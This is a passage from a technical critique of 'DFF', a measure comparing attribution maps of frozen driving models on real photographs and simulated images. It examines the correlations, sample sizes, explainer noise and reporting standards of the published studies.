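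Participants in a study by Bhusal and colleagues preferred the steadier maps. The researchers showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the gradient maps of 20 images from ordinary, adversarially trained and smoothed networks, without saying which was which. The students rated how sufficient each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Ordinary networks scored 2.08, adversarially trained ones 2.99 and smoothed ones 3.33. In a direct comparison, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible.

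The students had no way to check what the networks relied on, so they could judge only whether a map looked reasonable. Their average rating of the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 for the ordinary networks to 3.14 for the smoothed ones, even though the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets shown. The maps showed neither this loss nor the smoothed networks' much higher accuracy under attack, so a tester who relies on such maps risks placing more trust in a less accurate model.

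### The effect on a measured distance

Retraining can raise DFF even when it makes the maps steadier. If adversarial training halved the steering network's response to small pixel changes, the scores in its counterfactual maps would roughly double and DFF would quadruple, even if the evidence stayed in the same places. The same change would cut the distance between gradient maps to a quarter. A developer comparing the old and new networks should use the cosine similarity of the maps, or divide each network's distances by its own noise floor. The developer should also repeat the convergence check, because the search has a fixed number of steps and may fail more often on the new network.

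Sparser maps are more sensitive to misaligned pairs. If a map has its whole weight of 1 in a single grid cell, shifting that weight one cell to the right adds 2 to the sum of squared differences. If the weight is spread evenly over four cells in a row, the same shift adds only 0.125. A parked car that is slightly out of place in the simulated copy could therefore add up to 16 times as much to the sum when the map is sparser.

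DFF may benefit more from adversarial training than the gradient results suggest, because counterfactual searches on classifiers trained to resist attacks produced recognisable features instead of faint noise. If the same holds for steering, adversarial training would make the search's edits easier to interpret as well as steadier. A developer could check this with little effort by planting a patch in the retrained network, as Safaei and colleagues did, and measuring whether the share of the map on the patch rises above the 17% they found.

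## Reading the driving-simulation results

The main empirical claims of the DFF studies are that frozen driving models' decisive maps can differ even when their outputs agree, and that training an image generator on DFF can bring the maps closer together. The November 2026 paper repeated the first claim but found no benefit from the training. Changed evidence could explain these results, but so could explainer noise, differences in map strength, badly matched images and small samples.

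### Output agreement and DFF

*Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), a version of the original DFF paper, reports the correlation between output agreement and DFF on the held-out part of its 2,126 pairs. In November, Safaei and colleagues calculated the same correlation for 96 photographs, each compared with the output of ten generators, giving 960 cases per model. DFF is a distance, so the correlation should be negative if similar evidence goes with similar outputs. The table gives rank correlations, with 95% intervals where the papers report them.

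| Model | December, 425 held-out pairs | November, 960 cases | November, one average per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.208 (−0.40 to −0.01) | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | +0.33 (0.15 to 0.49) |
| Drivable area | −0.088 (−0.28 to 0.11) | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | −0.15 |
| Lane lines | +0.133 (−0.08 to 0.33) | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.21 (−0.39 to −0.01) |

All of these correlations are weak, and Safaei and colleagues conclude that output agreement does not determine whether the model used the same evidence. They also checked several other explanations. Leaving out three generators that had produced visibly broken images moved the drivable-area and lane-line correlations closer to zero (−0.07 and −0.06). The correlations also stayed mostly weak when they rescaled the maps or used gradient maps instead. DFF was only weakly related to LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity,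 and to the distance between the model's internal activations (correlations of at most 0.22 and 0.20 in absolute value).

These checks are good evidence that DFF does not duplicate the older measures, but a very noisy distance would pass them too. The last column of the table is weak evidence that noise plays some part. It averages the ten cases for each photograph, which removes some of the random error, and the steering and lane-line correlations are both further from zero there. But averaging also removes the differences between generators, so the two columns measure slightly different things.

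The steering result is the hardest to explain. With the same steering network throughout, the correlation was negative in December, positive on the November city scenes, and close to zero (−0.072) on the November forest and highway scenes. Noise unrelated to the output would weaken a correlation but not make it clearly positive. A change in the evidence the network relies on is also an odd explanation, since it would mean that the network steers more consistently when it relies on different things.

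The explainer's target may be responsible for the positive correlation. On nearly straight roads, two almost identical steering angles can fall on opposite sides of zero and get opposite targets, which could produce a high DFF despite high agreement. A tester could check this by recalculating the correlation without the pairs whose angles have opposite signs. Differences between the scenes could also produce a positive correlation if one scene had both steadier steering and maps that were farther apart.

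The samples contain fewer independent observations than their sizes suggest. All the pairs come from the five videos that Cabon and colleagues cloned, and neighbouring frames of a video are very similar. The December intervals are about as wide as 90 to 100 independent pairs would give, so the calculation either used fewer than 425 pairs or allowed for this similarity. Of the 96 November photographs, 54 come from one scene, 22 from another, and 20 from a stationary camera's video of an intersection. For the November intervals, Safaei and colleagues resampled whole photographs, which correctly treats the ten generated versions as related but also treats frames from the same video as independent.

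They then repeated the comparison on 60 pairs from the forest and highway scenes, which they had kept out of the generators' training. All three correlations were close to zero. They take this as support for the earlier finding, although noise could produce the same result. The steering association, the only clear one in the city scenes, did not recur.

Drivable area was also an exception in that its DFF on the forest and highway scenes had a correlation of −0.405 with the generated image's structural similarity to its target render. Poorer images may have caused the model to use different evidence. They may also have changed the overall strength of its maps, which dominates DFF for this model.

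### Pairs that look right but have distant maps

The December paper's clearest example of outputs that match while the evidence diverges comes from the drivable-area results. Training a generator only to match the model's output cut the output loss by 74%, while DFF rose by 16%. Both figures come from a single pair, frame 750 of the highway scene, in what the paper calls a pilot test.

The percentages also make the change look larger than it was. The overlap between the two drivable areas was already 98.3% and rose to 99.6%. DFF rose from 0.541 to 0.630, above the 90th percentile threshold of 0.570 but below the 95th percentile threshold of 0.699. DFF also rose, to 0.577, with a generator that was additionally trained to reduce it. The comparison used one pair and no repeated runs, so explainer noise alone could account for changes of this size.

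In November, Safaei and colleagues looked for such cases systematically. They ranked the 2,880 cases (960 per model) by apparent fidelity, which combined the image's similarity to its target render with the model's output agreement. For the mismatch between maps, they used the worse of the DFF and C-DFF ranks. By their rule, 426 cases (14.8%) had high apparent fidelity and high mismatch: 163 for steering, 116 for drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

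If apparent fidelity and mismatch were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5%, or about 389 cases. The observed total of 426 is about 37 higher, an excess the paper acknowledges is small. As the paper argues, a measure that merely tracked apparent fidelity would have given a share close to zero, but random mismatch scores would have given about 389 cases. The total of 426 is not an estimate of how often a model reaches the right output for the wrong reason.

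Even the excess is uncertain. Safaei and colleagues shuffled the mismatch ranks to estimate the range that chance would produce, and got 12.6% to 14.3%. The observed share is about three standard errors above the expected one. If the shuffling treated all 2,880 cases as independent, the range is too narrow, because ten cases share each photograph and three models process each image. Doubling the standard error would reduce the excess to 1.5 standard errors, well within the range of chance. Elsewhere in the paper, they discard an earlier shuffling test for this reason. The paper also describes the rule as "post-hoc" in one place and "pre-registered" in another, and a pre-registered rule would give more protection against choosing a favourable one.

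"High apparent fidelity" is also relative. Average output agreement over the whole benchmark was 0.32 for steering, 0.45 for drivable area and only 0.12 for lane lines, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper illustrates one case per model. The steering example, with an agreement of 0.94 and a difference of less than 1 degree, and the drivable-area example, with 0.83, are real matches. The lane-line example has an agreement of only 0.20, which ranks well among lane-line cases even though the two sets of detected lines hardly match. Counting only the cases that pass a fixed limit, such as a steering difference of 1 degree, would come closer to what a tester wants to know.

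Pairing error can produce these cases without any change in evidence. The rule measures visual similarity against the Virtual KITTI 2 render, while DFF compares the generated image with the photograph. If a tree in the render is in the wrong place relative to the photograph, a generator that copies the render faithfully will score well on visual similarity, but the decisive map may move with the tree.

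An experiment by Cabon and colleagues gives some independent reason to expect real changes in evidence. They fine-tuned a vehicle detector on either the five real videos or their clones, then used it to track vehicles in seven other real videos. Tracking accuracy was 83.9% after training on the real videos and 71.5% after training on the clones. The clones evidently differ from real video in ways that affect a network trained on them, but this result doesn't show whether a frozen steering network uses different evidence on the clones.

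So far, the same kinds of object have not consistently gained or lost weight from one study to the next. In October, Safaei and colleagues compared photographs with renders of the forest and highway scenes. For the steering model, terrain, walls and sky gained the most weight in the renders, while traffic signs, trucks and buildings lost the most. Poles gained weight for the other two models. In the November city scenes, poles, terrain, traffic lights and vegetation lost weight on average, and the apparent gains for sky, buildings and fences were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

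The two studies used different scenes and synthetic images, so their results do not contradict each other, but they don't yet show a consistent effect of simulation. Some of the November generators were also trained with a penalty on evidence in sky, vegetation, buildings and terrain, and Safaei and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts partly reflect that training.

### Training generators to reduce DFF

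In December, Safaei and colleagues reported that DFF-guided calibration lowered the average DFF on held-out pairs by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. Output agreement and visual similarity to the photographs improved at the same time. They described the reductions as consistent gains in how well the evidence matched.

The comparison was with the original Virtual KITTI 2 renders, not with the same generator trained without the DFF term, so any part of the new process could have caused the improvement. For lane lines, training on output agreement alone reduced DFF slightly more than training that included the DFF term. The calibrated images also looked more like the photographs, and even an explainer that only traced edges would give more similar maps for images that look more alike.

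The sizes are hard to interpret too. The reductions for drivable area and lane lines are about 4% and 1% of the corresponding 90th percentile thresholds, and the paper gives no intervals for them. The steering reduction is as large as its 90th percentile threshold, 0.064. An average distance cannot fall below zero, so the uncalibrated held-out pairs must have averaged at least 0.064, even though 90% of the calibration pairs were below that value. Either a few pairs with very large distances dominated the average, or the two figures come from different settings or scales.

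The November experiment had a better control. Safaei and colleagues trained a baseline generator only to reproduce its target images. They trained nine others with an added term for output agreement, DFF, or C-DFF, each aimed at one of the three driving models. The table gives the mean DFF for the driving model that each generator was trained to match.

| Model | Baseline | Guided by output agreement | Guided by DFF | Guided by C-DFF |
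|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 2.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.36 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Drivable area | 1.50 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Lane lines | 1.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.34 × 10⁻⁵ |

All three DFF-guided generators had a slightly or clearly higher mean DFF than the baseline, but after correction for multiple comparisons, none significantly improved DFF or C-DFF for any model. The steering results provide little evidence about DFF as a training signal because all three steering generators failed visually. In a separate check on 12 frames, all 36 of their images were far from their targets.

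Safaei and colleagues report this as a negative result that conflicts with their earlier one, and note that the experiment had limited power. With 96 pairs, a test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.29 standard deviations, before any correction for multiple comparisons. If the paired differences vary about as much as the baseline's own steering distances, this is a cut of roughly 30% in the mean. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller real improvement.

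They suggest two reasons for the difference from December. Retraining all of a generator's weights may be a harder optimisation problem than adjusting a few of its settings, and the November evaluation may be more demanding because it used only images of exactly matching dimensions. They propose to test this by running the December calibrator under the November protocol. However, the December paper's pseudocode updates the generator for 22,000 steps on a noise-prediction loss, which looks more like retraining than adjusting settings. If the pseudocode is accurate, the first reason is weaker.

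Other changes between the studies could matter just as much. The baseline changed from a raw render to a trained generator, which is harder to beat. The explainer changed from a mask search to a pixel search. The target image also changed. The December objective rewarded similarity to the photograph, while the November one rewarded similarity to the render. In November, the DFF term therefore pulled the generator towards the model's response to the photograph while the main term pulled the image towards the render. The proposed experiment would need to hold all of these fixed to show why the result changed.

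### How much weight a high distance deserves

Because the two explainers agree well only for drivable area, Safaei and colleagues conclude that DFF is a "population-level screening signal" and not a precise score for each generator. Under their asymmetric decision rule, a high distance can block simulation evidence, prioritize it for review or help explain it, while a low distance only reduces one kind of concern and does not certify safety.

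The December pilot test shows why caution about low distances is warranted. On one pair, a generator trained only on steering output reduced DFF from 0.361 to 0.278, so by DFF alone its image was an improvement on the original render. But its output loss rose to 0.3908, which corresponds to a steering difference of about 36 degrees.

The other half of the rule gives high distances more weight than the evidence supports, at least for blocking. It also fits poorly with the description of DFF as a population-level signal. Safaei and colleagues propose running ordinary image and output checks first, then using DFF to pick individual scenes for manual review, but a measure that describes a large set of pairs reasonably well can still be unreliable for choosing among them.

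The explainers agree so little on the steering and lane-line models that the choice of explainer largely determines which evidence the rule would block. Suppose a tester flags the 60 largest distances among the 600 forest and highway cases for each model. If the ranks from counterfactual and gradient maps follow a bivariate normal pattern, the published correlations imply that the two methods would share about 40 flagged cases for drivable area, 9 for steering and 8 for lane lines, compared with 6 expected by chance.

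The counterfactual maps may still be right. Sarpong and Commey propose a sequence of checks to run before treating a disagreement between explainers as substantive. The tester first confirms that both methods explain the same output and use features of the same size, then compares their baselines and their definitions of a missing feature, and then measures each method's approximation error. Gradient and counterfactual maps measure different things, so a tester can reasonably prefer the counterfactual map, but then needs other evidence that it is reliable for this pair.

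Even a fairly good detector can produce more false alarms than correct flags when real changes are rare. Suppose the evidence has changed in 5% of pairs, and the rule flags 80% of those and 6% of the rest. Only about 41% of the flagged pairs would have changed evidence. These rates are invented, and the DFF studies do not measure the real ones. The planted-patch experiment shows that the steering maps respond to one strong change, but it cannot show how often an ordinary pair gets a high distance for reasons other than changed evidence.

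When testers use the distance to choose which pairs to review first, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, and a noisy measure may still be worth using if it does better than picking pairs at random. Blocking pairs is riskier. If sharp local behaviour in the steering network causes large distances, blocking removes the scenes where the network is most sensitive to small changes, and the remaining simulation results may look better than they should. A tester should therefore investigate a high distance before discarding the pair. The most direct way is to hide the region in question on both images and compare how far the steering angle moves. If hiding the sky changes the angle on the synthetic image but not on the real one, the tester has a good reason to reject that pair, whatever its DFF.

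### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey's checklist for attribution studies covers the explained output, the size of the features, the sampling and seeds, the results of sanity checks and the known ways in which the method fails. For DFF, Safaei and colleagues also advise keeping the identity of each pair, the model version, the exact cropping and padding, and each pair's distance alongside its ordinary image and output scores. Based on these proposals and the problems in the published results, a report of a paired comparison should state:

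- the frozen model's version and preprocessing, and the output that the maps explain
- the source of the image pairs, the rule for matching them, and any objects known to be out of place
- the question that the explainer answers and its settings, including the target, its direction, the penalties, the number of steps and the seeds
- the share of searches that reached their target, separately for real and synthetic images
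- the noise floor for both kinds of image, in the same units as the distance
- the results of randomising the model's weights and of planting known evidence
- the grid size, and how much of each distance comes from map strength and how much from pattern
- output agreement in absolute terms, such as degrees of steering angle
- the number of separate scenes, and whether the intervals allow for similar frames and shared photographs
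- the origin of each threshold, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results
- the number of flagged pairs that a second suitable explainer or a direct change to the images confirmed
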